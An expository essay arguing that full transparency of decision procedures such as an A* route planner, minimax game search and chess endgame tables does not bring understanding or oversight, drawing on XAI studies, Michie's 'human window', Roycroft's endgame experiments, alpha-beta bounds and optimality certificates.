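# Why full transparency of a decision procedure does not make its choices understandable

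## What it means to see everything a decision procedure does

A decision procedure is an explicit method that takes a situation and returns a choice. Examples include route planners, chess programs and printed tables of rules. Many are completely transparent, or inspectable, meaning that anyone can read the code, the data it works on and a record of every step. People who ask for transparency usually also want to know why the procedure chose what it chose, and to be able to stop it when it chooses badly. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford observed in *Seeing without knowing* (2016) that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The same assumption underlies some of the hope that researchers will oversee neural networks by reading their internal computations. The assumption is easiest to test on procedures where nothing is hidden.

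### One planner, start to finish

A map has four places, S, A, B and G. Roads run from S to A at a cost of 2, from S to B at a cost of 4, from A to G at a cost of 9, and from B to G at a cost of 4. A planner has to find the lowest-cost route from S to G. It also has estimates of the remaining cost to G, which are 3 from A, 4 from B, and 0 from G.

The planner keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet examined. For each one, it adds the cost of getting there to the estimated cost from there to the goal. It examines the place with the lowest total, works out the cost of taking each onward road, and adds the place each road leads to to the list. If it finds a cheaper way to a place already on the list, it keeps the cheaper one. It stops when the place with the lowest total is the goal. Here is the complete run.

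| Step | Place examined | What the planner works out | Waiting list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 2 + 3 = 5; B: 4 + 4 = 8 | A (5), B (8) |
| 2 | A | G through A: 2 + 9 = 11 | B (8), G (11) |
| 3 | B | G through B: 4 + 4 = 8, cheaper than 11 | G (8) |
| 4 | G | Goal reached; return S-B-G at cost 8 | none |

After step 2 the planner already has a complete route to G, with a total of 11. It doesn't return that route, because B has a total of 8 and might lead to a better one, which it does.

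This table contains most of the vocabulary of planning. A *state* is a situation the traveler can be in, which here is a place. An *action* takes the traveler from one state to another, and each action has a *cost*. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The estimate of the remaining cost is a *heuristic*, and *search* means considering possible actions in some order until a plan is found. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced the method used here, A* (pronounced "A-star"). It came out of work on Shakey, a mobile robot meant to plan its own movements.

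*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives a compact notation for these ideas. A planning problem Π includes a transition function δ: A × S → S × ℝ, which takes an action and a state and returns the next state and a cost, so that δ(drive to B, S) = (B, 4). A planning algorithm takes Π and a property τ that the plan should have, and returns a plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ whose cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. Establishing the property "no plan reaches G at lower cost" takes more than establishing "this plan reaches G". The road planner's plan has the stronger property because the planner's estimates never exceed the true remaining cost (3 against 9 at A, 4 against 4 at B). No route through a place can therefore cost less than that place's total, and once G heads the list at 8, no unfinished route can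 cost less than 8.

In a game, the program must also account for an opponent. It builds a *game tree* of its own moves and the possible replies, assigns a value to the position at the end of each branch, and works backwards. It takes the highest value on its own turns and assumes the lowest on the opponent's, a rule called *minimax*. If one move allows replies worth 3 or 9 to the program and another allows replies worth 5 or 6, the program picks the second, since 5 is the better worst case. A chess program can rarely follow the branches to the end of the game, so the values it works back from are themselves heuristics. Search is unnecessary when the best moves have been worked out in advance, as in an endgame table, which lists the best move for every position with a given small set of pieces. Chakraborti and colleagues would call such a table a *policy*, because it gives an action for every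 state and not just for the states along one route.

### What the open record contains

Full transparency gives the reader of the road planner the rule, the map, the costs, the estimates and the table above. The reader can redo every addition, run the program again and get the same result, and be certain that nothing else, such as a payment to send traffic through B, influenced the choice. That certainty is valuable, and larger planners offer it too. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) points out that in most planners each choice is deterministic, repeatable and the product of a specific mechanism, so the reason for it is transparent "to the programmer, at least".

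*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) lists eight things that can prevent a person from understanding a computer system. Publication directly removes only one of them, intentional concealment. The others are complexity, representations foreign to human readers, missing skills, missing tools, a lack of time or computing power, dependence on other people's expertise, and lost knowledge. For example, companies that still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, have every right to read their own code but lack people who can. The paper adds that these barriers depend on the reader, so an expert may understand a system that a layperson with the same files does not.

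### Five tests of understanding

Transparency is fairly easy to define, but researchers disagree about what understanding is. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes it as the mental organization that makes a person's competence robust, rather than a feeling or the competence itself. Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, separate comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", or knowing how to do or decide something. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, define understanding more practically, through testable abilities: recognizing what an output means, assessing it, predicting it, intervening on the system, explaining it, and designing one. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a study of requirements for systems that explain themselves,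 adopts this definition.

The ability view has a clear advantage for questions about oversight because people can fail its test. Choosing it also loses little, since observers must rely on outward indicators even on the "mental organization" view. Five abilities recur in arguments about transparent procedures, and the road planner is small enough to show what each one requires.

In the most literal sense, understanding a procedure means being able to carry out its steps. Someone given the map, the estimates, the rule and a pencil should be able to arrive at S-B-G in reasonable time. This is usually called simulatability. Sokol and Flach (2021) argue in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a person can replicate a transparent process without understanding it. They cite John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in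 Chinese by following a rulebook. Similarly, a ten-year-old could fill in the table above without knowing why the planner kept going after it had found a route at 11.

Checking correctness involves two questions, whether the program followed its rule and whether the answer is right by the program's own specification. If the estimate at B is raised from 4 to 8, B's total becomes 12, G comes up first at 11, and the planner returns S-A-G. Every line of that run obeys the rule, but the answer is wrong because the estimate at B is too high. The test is therefore whether a person or a machine, given a finished plan and the claim that no other plan has a lower total, can confirm or refute that claim. A record that lets a machine do this is called a certificate, and it can serve its purpose without anyone learning anything from it. Chakraborti and colleagues describe certificates which prove that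 a planning problem has no solution, and remark that these can get complicated and are not meant for end users.

In a test of prediction, people see a new map and must predict the program's route before it has run. The test needs a time limit or a ban on writing things down, since otherwise people can carry out the program's steps themselves.

A what-if question is about what would happen if one thing changed. For example, the cost from A to G would have to fall below 6 for the planner to go through A, because at 6 the two routes tie at 8. The number 6 appears nowhere in the run. If instead the estimate at A rose from 3 to 7, A's total would become 9, and the planner would reach G through B and stop without examining A. The plan would be the same, although the record would look quite different.

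Then there is spotting errors, where "error" means a choice that is bad for the people concerned, whatever the specification allows. The test mixes in cases of this kind and counts how many people catch. Suppose the road from B to G floods every spring and nobody entered that on the map. The run is flawless, S-B-G really is the cheapest route on the map, and the driver ends up looking at a river. No amount of reading the procedure would reveal the problem to someone who knew nothing about the river. Judging whether a system, as specified, will do what people want of it is called validation. (If the planner's map is right and the driver's beliefs are wrong, the remedy is to correct the driver, which planning researchers call model reconciliation.)

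*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared people's ability to run a model by hand with their ability to predict its output for a changed input. The study gave 1,000 online participants small models trained on invented data to give a yes-or-no output: decision trees, logistic regressions (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and neural networks with a single hidden layer of three units. Participants first ran each model by hand, using a form that led them through the arithmetic. They then predicted its output after a small change to the input, with their earlier calculations in view but no boxes for new ones. Of the 930 people whose answers counted, 717 ran the tree correctly, 592 the regression and 556 the network. For the changed input, 719 predicted the tree's output correctly, 579 the regression's and 499 the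 network's.

For trees and regressions, the two abilities were roughly matched across the group, though the totals can't show whether the same people passed both. For the network, they began to diverge. The group gave 499 correct answers, close to the roughly 465 expected from blind guessing, even though the network had only three hidden units and every weight was on the page.

People who can predict a model's output can still be worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people priced New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight, but its predictions were the same for everyone. People who saw the coefficients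 of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But when the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 per bathroom, people who could see the coefficients corrected it less than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected information overload, so in the last experiment they added a note pointing out the odd apartments, and the difference nearly disappeared. In another version, participants priced the apartments themselves before seeing the model, and those who could see its workings corrected it better than in the earlier rounds. These results don't show that transparency makes people worse at catching mistakes in general. The participants were laypeople, and the harm seems to have come from where their attention went. But the result does rule out using success at prediction as a measure of the ability to spot errors.

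### Transparency of what?

Many writers on machine learning use "transparency" to mean more than open files, which causes some confusion. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) connects the word with a sense of how the model works and distinguishes three levels. *Simulatability* means that a person can take the model's input and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm that produced the model, for instance whether anyone can prove that training settles on a unique solution.

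Lipton designed the scheme for trained predictive models, but it also applies to planners with some adjustment. The road planner is simulatable, and it is decomposable because every number in it is a road cost or an estimate of one. It isn't trained, so the closest equivalent to algorithmic transparency is the proof that the method finds a lowest-cost route if its estimates are never too high.

Lipton notes that a decision tree can grow enormous while the path from its root to any one answer stays short, so a person might be able to follow each decision without ever taking in the whole tree. He concludes that rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy example of either. A search program, by contrast, tends to have a short rule and long runs. A street grid of 20 by 20 blocks has 441 crossings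 and about 138 billion routes between opposite corners that never double back. The planner may have to examine several hundred of those crossings, and a determined person could still work through that many steps.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel instead distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), knowing how the code realizes that algorithm (structural transparency), and knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with its hardware and data (run transparency). Any of them can be present without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function their code was supposed to compute, but when they computed it with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the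 electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which no one could detect by examining the algorithm or the code. In the road example, if a clerk types 4 for the road from B to G when the correct figure is 14, the error is in the data of that run, and the algorithm and code are still correct.

Creel also thinks simulatability, as Lipton words it, is too weak a requirement. Stepping from one input to one output shows only that a single path is traceable, and that path might be the one that produces an immediate error message. She allows that Lipton may have meant every path. Her deeper objection is to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human lifetime. Even someone who finished might not understand how the steps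 interact to produce the result, or how much each one contributed. Faster readers or better tools would solve the problem of time, but if Creel is right, they would not guarantee this understanding.

### The argument in numbered form

The claim that seeing everything is not enough can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Everything is visible.** The code, the model, the inputs and every step of the run are open to anyone who wants to look.

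2. **Visibility secures checking.** With the record in hand, a person or a machine can confirm that the procedure followed its rule and, where the specification is exact enough, that the answer is correct by that specification. For long runs it will have to be a machine.

3. **Understanding a choice needs more than checking.** It means being able to say what the choice depends on, to predict it in new cases and to tell when it is wrong. Sokol and Flach's example is the decision tree: a small one can explain itself to a reader who knows what its features mean, while a large one, just as open, no longer does.

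4. **Oversight needs understanding of some kind.** Oversight is people's ability to catch, correct or block a system's bad choices, and Speith and colleagues hold that it can only be ensured when certain people understand the system. The words "of some kind" leave room for dispute. If an automatic check is enough to block a bad choice, the understanding required may be very thin.

5. **Therefore visibility alone does not secure oversight.** This follows only if seeing everything fails, at least sometimes, to bring the necessary understanding along with it. On a map with four roads it hardly ever fails: a minute with the table is enough to answer almost any question about the planner's choice, though not to find out about the flood.

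## Perfect chess endgame tables that experts could not learn from by reading

The road planner took four steps to reach its choice, while a program that plays a chess ending from a table takes one: it looks up the position and plays the move listed there. Anyone can open the table, and if its builders made no mistakes, no move in it can be improved on. Yet chess experts have struggled for decades to work out how the moves in such tables win or defend. Endgame tables are therefore a good test of whether openness brings understanding, because neither a complicated procedure nor bad moves can easily explain the experts' difficulty.

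### Building a table backwards from checkmate

Take the table for White's king and rook against Black's king. The builder lists every way of placing these pieces on the board, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and then works backwards from the end of the game. (Chess notation letters the columns a to h and numbers the rows 1 to 8 from White's side.)

1. Mark every position in which Black is to move and is already in checkmate as distance 0. In one of them the white king is on b6, the white rook on c8 and the black king on a8.
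2. Take back a White move. If White can reach a distance-0 position in one move, the position is at distance 1. With the rook on c1 instead of c8, White mates by moving it up the column.
3. Take back a Black move. A position with Black to move is at distance 2 only if *every* legal move leads to a position that already has a mark. Put the black king on b8 and leave the white pieces on b6 and c1. Black can't step next to the white king or onto the rook's column, so the only move is to a8, and mate follows.
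4. Take back another White move. In the same position with White to move there is no immediate mate, but White can play the rook from c1 to c2. Black still has to go to a8, so the distance is 3.
5. Repeat until a pass adds no new marks. In the positions left over, White can't force a win.

Captures and promotions lead into a different ending, so the builder needs the results for those pieces first.

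Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, states the rule formally. S(v) is the set of positions one legal move away from v, and Iₙ is the set of positions at distance n. A position v with White to move belongs to I₂ᵢ₊₁ if some member of S(v) is in I₂ᵢ and v is not already marked. A position v with Black to move belongs to I₂ᵢ₊₂ if some member of S(v) is in I₂ᵢ₊₁, all of S(v) lies in I₀ ∪ … ∪ I₂ᵢ₊₁, and v is not already marked. Requiring only some of White's moves but all of Black's to lead to marked positions is the minimax rule again. When playing from the finished table, White always moves to the position with the lowest available distance, and Black to the one with the highest.

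Checking an endgame table doesn't require anyone to learn anything about chess. A machine can check any entry against its neighbors. If White is to move and the distance is 7, there must be a move to a position at distance 6 and none to anything lower. Tables can still contain errors, though. Niblett mentions one for rook and pawn against rook that left out positions where the pawn must become a knight, which made some of its entries unreliable. He thinks the only practical safeguard is for someone else to build the table again independently. Three people did this for rook against knight, and their results agreed.

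The entry from step 4 contains only a move, rook to c2, and a distance of 3. A chess player would explain the move by saying that White wants to pass the turn, because Black is safe until forced to move. Players call this *zugzwang*. The table doesn't store this idea, and the program that built the table didn't use it. The program only compared distances, so a complete log of how it arrived at the entry wouldn't contain the idea either. The log would show that every Black reply leads to a position from which White mates. Here a reader can follow that chain in a few seconds and work out the idea, but when the win takes sixty moves, the chain branches far beyond anything a reader can follow.

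### Queen against rook in Toronto

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a table of about 4 million entries for king and queen against king and rook to a computing congress in Toronto. The side with the queen wins from all but a few special positions, and masters could ordinarily count on beating any human defender. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day tried many times to win with the queen against Thompson's program, but could not.

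According to an account by the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie, reprinted in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the two masters wanted to know the key ideas behind the defense. Neither the program nor Thompson could supply them, because the table contained nothing resembling "ideas, concepts, themes, goals". Michie called the missing part a "conceptual interface".

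Niblett gives a more specific reason for the masters' failure. The best defense often separates the rook from its king, which chess theory advised against because a queen can easily capture a stray rook. The advice is sensible for people, who avoid positions too complicated for them to calculate, but the table didn't have that limit. A master with the power to veto the program's moves might well have vetoed some of the best ones, so experts may not be able to reliably spot a system's errors by inspection.

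After Toronto, in 1978, the grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen against BELLE, a chess program using the table. According to Rubery, in *Mark Rubery Chess*, Browne failed to win within 50 moves, the limit after which a player may claim a draw if nobody has captured a piece or moved a pawn. He came back better prepared and won the rook on move 50. *Browne v Belle*, by DavidMMIX, points out that the last 16 moves of that game repeat a single device, zugzwang. So a strong player could learn a method for beating a perfect defense, and part of that method is simple enough to name.

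### What people can follow and what they can grasp

Michie thought that failures like the one in Toronto involved confusing two abilities, carrying out a procedure and understanding it. Van Emden and Vellino explain his distinction by comparing four ways to program the queen-against-rook endgame.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person grasp it? |
|---|---|---|---|
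| Full table | Looks up the position | Yes | No |
| Rules for moves | Tests features of the position, then plays the move paired with them | Yes | Only if the features mean something to people |
| Rules for subgoals | Tests features, picks an intermediate goal, then searches a short way for it | Yes, if there are few subgoals | Yes |
| Full search | Follows the rules of chess to the end of every line | No | Yes |

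Anyone who can look up a name in a telephone directory could play the ending perfectly from a printed copy of the full table. The table therefore easily passes the test of simulatability. In Michie's terms, it is "human-executable" but not "human-intelligible", because nothing in an entry shows how its move helps to force mate. A full search program is short and easy to check, so people can understand it, but they can't carry it out themselves because nobody can hold more than a few layers of moves and replies in mind.

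Full search is intelligible only in a limited sense. A reader can understand the program, which amounts to the rules of chess plus the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss, but still can't say what any particular move depends on. The promising programs lie between full search and a complete table, and people can both carry them out and understand them. Michie called this overlap the *human window*. He wanted designers to find out whether a task has such a window and, if it does, to build the program inside it so that a human expert can monitor it. The operators of an automated steel mill at Hoogovens had been unable to monitor the mill's program.

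Van Emden and Vellino add that programs inside the window need not cost more, because they need less memory than the table and less computation than a full search. They concede that for queen against rook this holds only in an idealized market, since even the cheapest real computer can now store the whole table.

It can also be hard to write a program that falls within the window. Michie had designed a language for writing programs of the subgoal type, and his colleague Ivan Bratko used it to write advice for the side with the knight in rook against knight. Niblett checked the advice against a table and found errors in the first version and then in the second. He concluded that attempts to write a correct strategy this way led to something hard to modify and "conceptually opaque". He did produce a provably correct strategy for king and pawn against king, a much simpler ending. Together, the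 results suggest that requiring perfect play can take a readable program outside the window.

### Roycroft against two bishops and a table

The most direct test of whether an expert can learn from a table had one subject, John Roycroft. He edited the endgame magazine *EG* and was among the world's leading authorities on endgames, though he did not play at master strength. He had also done well with tables before, playing every move perfectly in a test of rook against knight, another ending that nobody had fully understood before a table existed.

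For the new experiment he chose two bishops against a knight, because he expected it to be too hard for an unaided specialist. Players had known Kling and Horwitz's defensive formation since 1851, in which the knight stands next to a corner square with its king nearby, and they generally considered the ending a draw. Thompson's table, computed at Roycroft's suggestion, showed that the bishops win from nearly every starting position, even against that formation. Roycroft puts the number of positions at about 250 million.

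Roycroft's paper *Expert Against Oracle* accompanies *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), the final report on a research project funded by the US Army. He began preparing in October 1984 with minimal access to the table, then played the bishops from ten positions against its perfect defense. After that he could consult the table without limit, and for any position it would return all the best moves and the length of the shortest win. He was then tested again.

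| | Before unlimited access | After unlimited access |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Not won | 2 | 2 abandoned, 1 lost to a communication error |
| Move efficiency | 38% | 51.4% |

Move efficiency, which compares his play with the table's best play, rose by about 13 percentage points. The number of wins hardly changed, and with only ten positions a difference of one win means nothing. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but had not mastered the whole ending. That seems fair, provided "partial" gets as much emphasis as "mastery".

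These figures support only limited conclusions. They come from one unusual man, Roycroft, and his second test came after more practice as well as more access. He also knew something about the table's play beforehand, since he had published samples of it in 1983 along with his own description. Efficiency is a crude measure too, because a player who wins slowly by a method he understands scores worse than one who stumbles on a short win. The scores before unlimited access are still notable, because Roycroft won eight times out of ten against perfect defense in an ending that the books had given as a draw.

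The table supplied only moves and distances, so Roycroft had to invent concepts to learn from it, including ones he called the "box" and the "pseudo-fortress". He also divided a win of maximum length into five phases. In the first, White frees a trapped piece. In the second, Black retreats into the Kling and Horwitz formation. In the third, White drives the black king out of it by reaching one of only four known positions. In the fifth, which takes up the last dozen moves or so, White wins the knight. The fourth phase lasts more than twenty moves, appears in no textbook and proceeds at times with "excruciating slowness and mystery", which suggests that Roycroft could identify this phase but not explain it.

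### Thirteen invitations and three replies

Roycroft and the Michies next turned to an ending they considered harder still, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen chess experts a winning line of maximum length, 71 moves, and asked them to describe its main features. The invitation included Roycroft's five phases for the earlier ending as an optional model. Michie and Hayes-Michie call all thirteen "Grandmasters", although their own list gives only four of them that title: Pal Benko, John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman.

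Three people replied, all asking to remain anonymous, and ten did not reply. Michie and Hayes-Michie suppose that the complexity of the problem had awed the ten, but they may just have been busy, so little can be concluded from their silence.

The replies are better evidence. One correspondent found the line "very hard to understand" and saw recurring features, such as sudden long-distance moves by the queen, but no special phases. Another saw three phases, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a dog herding sheep into a pen. A third, who wrote the longest reply, divided the play after moves 5, 24 and 60. All three experts had the same complete record, but they disagreed about whether it had distinct parts, and the two who thought it did divided it in different places.

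The writer of the longest reply had doubts about the exercise. He recognized every maneuver he noted in the line: driving the king to the edge, attacking from two sides, losing a move on purpose. But he couldn't find any pattern that would tell a player when to use each one, and he suspected there was none. In translating the line for humans, he wrote, "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" He estimated that the best players can foresee barely a tenth of such a distance.

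He still thought the table had some use. It had shown that the queen wins unless Black can reach one fortress, known since the eighteenth century. A player who knows this will try to win where he might previously have agreed to a draw. He also thought teachers could devise patterns, "real or imaginary", that would be good enough to win with, even if not in the fewest moves.

### Getting human rules out of tables

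Others have since had more success with that idea than the thirteen invitations would suggest. The most thorough early attempt, Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), had the more limited aim of finding rules to tell whether White can win in two endings. One was king and pawn against king, with 83,622 legal positions when Black is to move. The other was king and rook against king and a pawn one step from promotion, with 209,718 legal positions. The masters Shapiro consulted believed that no human could ever write a complete set of rules for the second ending.

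Shapiro used a program called ID3, which learns a decision tree from examples. When ID3 worked on an ending as a whole, it needed only 304 examples for one ending and 175 for the other. The trees it produced were completely correct, but no one could make sense of them. For the structured version, an expert first divided the problem into smaller questions that a player would recognize, such as whether White can safely capture the rook, or whether Black is threatening to check the king and win what stands behind it. The expert then supplied examples for each question, ID3 learned a small tree for each, and another tree combined the answers. The resulting rules were also completely correct, and chess experts could read them and check them against a position in their heads.

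Shapiro's rules fall within the human window, at least for telling wins from draws and losses, but they don't show how to win. Their structure came from the expert, not from the table. Later experiments took up the separate question of whether people who can read learned rules can also apply them correctly.

Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted to automate the expert's part as well. They describe CIGOL, a program that could propose new concepts. Given two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, it first proposed a false generalization, which the user rejected. It then proposed a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, labeled it "p39", and prompted the user for a better name. The user typed "adjacent". The program had found the relation, but a person had to recognize it as adjacency. In December 1988 the researchers were still testing CIGOL on which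 positions with two kings and a rook are legal, a much simpler problem than queen against two bishops.

John Nunn, one of the four grandmasters on the invitation list, instead did the work by hand. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, he analyzed over twenty types of ending with the help of Thompson's tables. In a 1998 article that accompanies Haworth's *Chess endgame news* (2019), Guy Haworth and M. Velliste call the books groundbreaking and credit Nunn with finding new concepts and simplifying theory so that players could use it at the board. Nunn expected the explanations to keep improving, "in more human friendly terms". Even queen against rook now has a named defensive idea of the sort Berliner and Day were asking for, which Nunn calls a "third-rank defence". Rubery shows a position in which Black has set it up.

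Later programs have aimed at teachable play instead of the shortest win. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, propose a method that automatically divides an ending, such as queen against rook, into stages with different objectives. The thirteen experts had been asked to do something similar by eye. The program then learns a separate way to evaluate positions in each stage. Sadikov and Bratko later worked with Matej Guid and Martin Možina on *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), which covers mate with bishop and knight, a notoriously difficult ending to teach. An expert gave reasons for moves in positions that the learned rules got wrong, and the program had to use those reasons in its next set of rules. As in Shapiro's work, the table ensured that the strategy was correct, and a person supplied many of the concepts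 used to express it.

### Size or missing concepts

The tables have meanwhile grown much larger. The set for seven pieces, kings included, covers about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions, according to *Op1*, an article by the free chess site Lichess. Lichess has also put part of the eight-piece set online, which adds 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions and takes up 63 tebibytes. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ eight-piece positions in all. In May 2026 the programmer behind the widely used Syzygy tables announced software that can in principle generate the complete set, and soon made the first two tables with it. The full set would fill an estimated 1.5 to 2 petabytes, according to syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, and nobody has volunteered to host it.

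Size only partly explains why people can't learn from these tables. At one position per second, a person would need about 13 million years to read the seven-piece tables, but only 46 days without sleep to read the Toronto table, and less than a day to read the one for king and pawn against king with Black to move. Even that last ending gave trouble, although in most of White's wins with Black to move, the pawn simply runs to the far end of the board. According to Shapiro, the chess manuals contained only scrappy and vague rules for it, and Haworth and Velliste describe how programmers kept adding rules but still failed to cover a few positions.

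Shapiro's two sets of rules come closest to separating the effect of size from the effect of concepts. Both covered the same 209,718 positions without error and were tiny compared with the table, but only the set organized around a player's questions made sense to players. So compressing a table is not enough, and the concepts matter too. However, dividing a problem into questions also makes each piece of the answer shorter, so some of the benefit may have come from having less to read at a time.

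An ending's size still matters, because it determines how hard the concepts are to find and test. Roycroft mastered rook against knight but only partly mastered two bishops against knight, which has one more piece and many times as many positions. In a short ending, a player can try a new principle on examples and see within a few moves whether it works, but in a 71-move win, a good principle may not produce a visible benefit until long after the player has lost track of the play.

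For queen against rook, missing concepts seem to be the main obstacle. Browne needed a method and had one within about a year of Toronto, although the table was no smaller. In the largest endings, some perfect play may have no short description in human terms, a possibility the anonymous correspondent raised. If so, a better explanation would have nothing to uncover. Failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that none exists, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) have since extracted new chess concepts even from the neural network AlphaZero. But nobody has shown that every correct table must contain ideas a person could use.

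## Why a complete record of the search is not a reason for the choice

An endgame table contains only moves and distances, so a player who wants ideas has to supply them. A search program's log is fuller: it lists everything the program examined, in order and with scores, so a reader can trace how the program arrived at its choice. But people who ask why a route or a move is best want to know how it compares with the others, and much of the log only records where the program looked first.

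### A true answer of no use

Suppose a driver asks why the road planner examined A before B. "Because A had the lower total, 5 against 8" is a correct and complete answer. The same kind of answer can't explain why the route goes through B, because A had both the lower total and the lower estimate for the rest of the route. The route goes through B because the road from A to G adds a lot to the total, which the planner took into account only at step 2. Until then, every score in the log was better for A, which the planner later rejected.

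Fox and colleagues argue that a better heuristic value is not a valid explanation of a planner's choice unless someone translates it into terms the user cares about. Magazzeni, in *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, calls the heuristic answer "quick (and useless)". Many planners estimate the heuristic value by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything. A robot that drives from the kitchen to the hall then counts as being in both rooms, and a value of 14 may mean 14 steps in this easier problem, not in the real one.

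Some questions about a plan do have short answers. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the network within its thermal limits during the evening peak, when demand would be too high to rearrange the flows. An engineer could work out that reason from the plan and the model of the network, without reading the search log. But the reason explains only the purpose of the action, not why this plan is better than another that would also have kept the network within its limits.

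Heuristic values can contribute to that second kind of reason if they come with a guarantee, such as the road planner's guarantee that its estimates never exceed the true remaining cost. Planners whose estimates lack this guarantee can't offer such a reason, and sometimes none exists. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) point out in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* that once a problem involves time and real-valued quantities, we can't expect a planner to produce optimal plans, and a user's suggestion may be better.

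### The size of the reason for a best move

Calling a move the best makes a claim about every other move. In a game, the claim also covers the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. *Alpha-beta search*, the standard refinement of minimax, doesn't have to examine most of these lines of play individually because it skips the ones that can't affect the result.

In the earlier example, one move allows replies worth 3 or 9 to the program and another allows replies worth 5 or 6. If the program starts with the second move, it finds that this move guarantees 5. It then examines the first move and finds the reply worth 3. It can stop there, because the opponent can choose that reply, so the first move guarantees no more than 3 whatever the remaining reply is worth. The program has examined three of the four end positions.

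Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analyzed the general case in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975). If every position offers b moves and the program looks d turns ahead, the smallest possible number of end positions is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈d/2⌉ and ⌊d/2⌋ are half of d rounded up and down. The formula has two main terms because an exact value needs two proofs:

- To show that the position is worth *at least* v, the program needs one good move at each of its own turns, but it must deal with every reply. That takes b^⌊d/2⌋ end positions.
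- To show that it is worth *at most* v, the program must go through all of its own moves, with one good reply to each. That takes b^⌈d/2⌉.

The formula subtracts 1 because the two sets share exactly one end position, the one reached when both sides play the moves these proofs rely on. For the small example, with b = 2 and d = 2, the formula gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. At a depth of 10, or five moves by each side, the complete tree has about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ end positions. A person reading one per second without sleeping would need some 87 million years. Alpha-beta can skip nearly all of these positions but still leaves far too many for a person to read. It must examine at least 35⁵ + 35⁵ − 1 = 105,043,749, which would take over three years to read at the same rate.

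Proving only that the move is best, which is all a player wants to know, takes almost as much work as proving exactly what it is worth. The program still has to show that its move is worth at least v, which takes 35⁵ end positions, and that each of the 34 other moves is worth no more than v, which takes 35⁴ apiece. The total is 103,543,125, about 1.4 percent fewer than for the exact value. Nearly half of those positions come after moves that the program didn't play.

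Real searches can examine more or fewer positions than this calculation gives. Alpha-beta reaches the minimum only if it tries the best moves first, so in practice it examines more. But different move orders often lead to the same position, and a program that detects this can reuse its earlier work. Strong chess programs also skip moves that merely look bad. This makes the record much shorter, but it no longer shows that the chosen move is best. Even the full 105 million positions show only that the move is best according to the program's estimates ten turns ahead.

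### Certificates that a machine can check

The reason for a best choice doesn't have to list the alternatives one at a time. For the road planner, write 8 next to S, 6 next to A, 4 next to B and 0 next to G. Then check that the number at the start of each road is no greater than the road's cost plus the number at its end:

| Road | Check |
|---|---|
| S to A | 8 ≤ 2 + 6 |
| S to B | 8 ≤ 4 + 4 |
| A to G | 6 ≤ 9 + 0 |
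| B to G | 4 ≤ 4 + 0 |

Adding these inequalities along any route from S to G cancels the numbers in the middle and shows that the route's total is at least 8. The four numbers are a certificate that S-B-G is optimal, and a reader can check them without knowing how the planner searched. On the street grid of 20 by 20 blocks, such a certificate needs 441 numbers and one check for each direction of travel on 840 stretches of road. Its size depends on the map, not on the number of routes, which was 138 billion.

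Most planning problems have too many states for anyone to list. A problem described by 60 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open or a truck is loaded, can have more than 10¹⁸ states, so a certificate for it has to describe whole sets of states at once.

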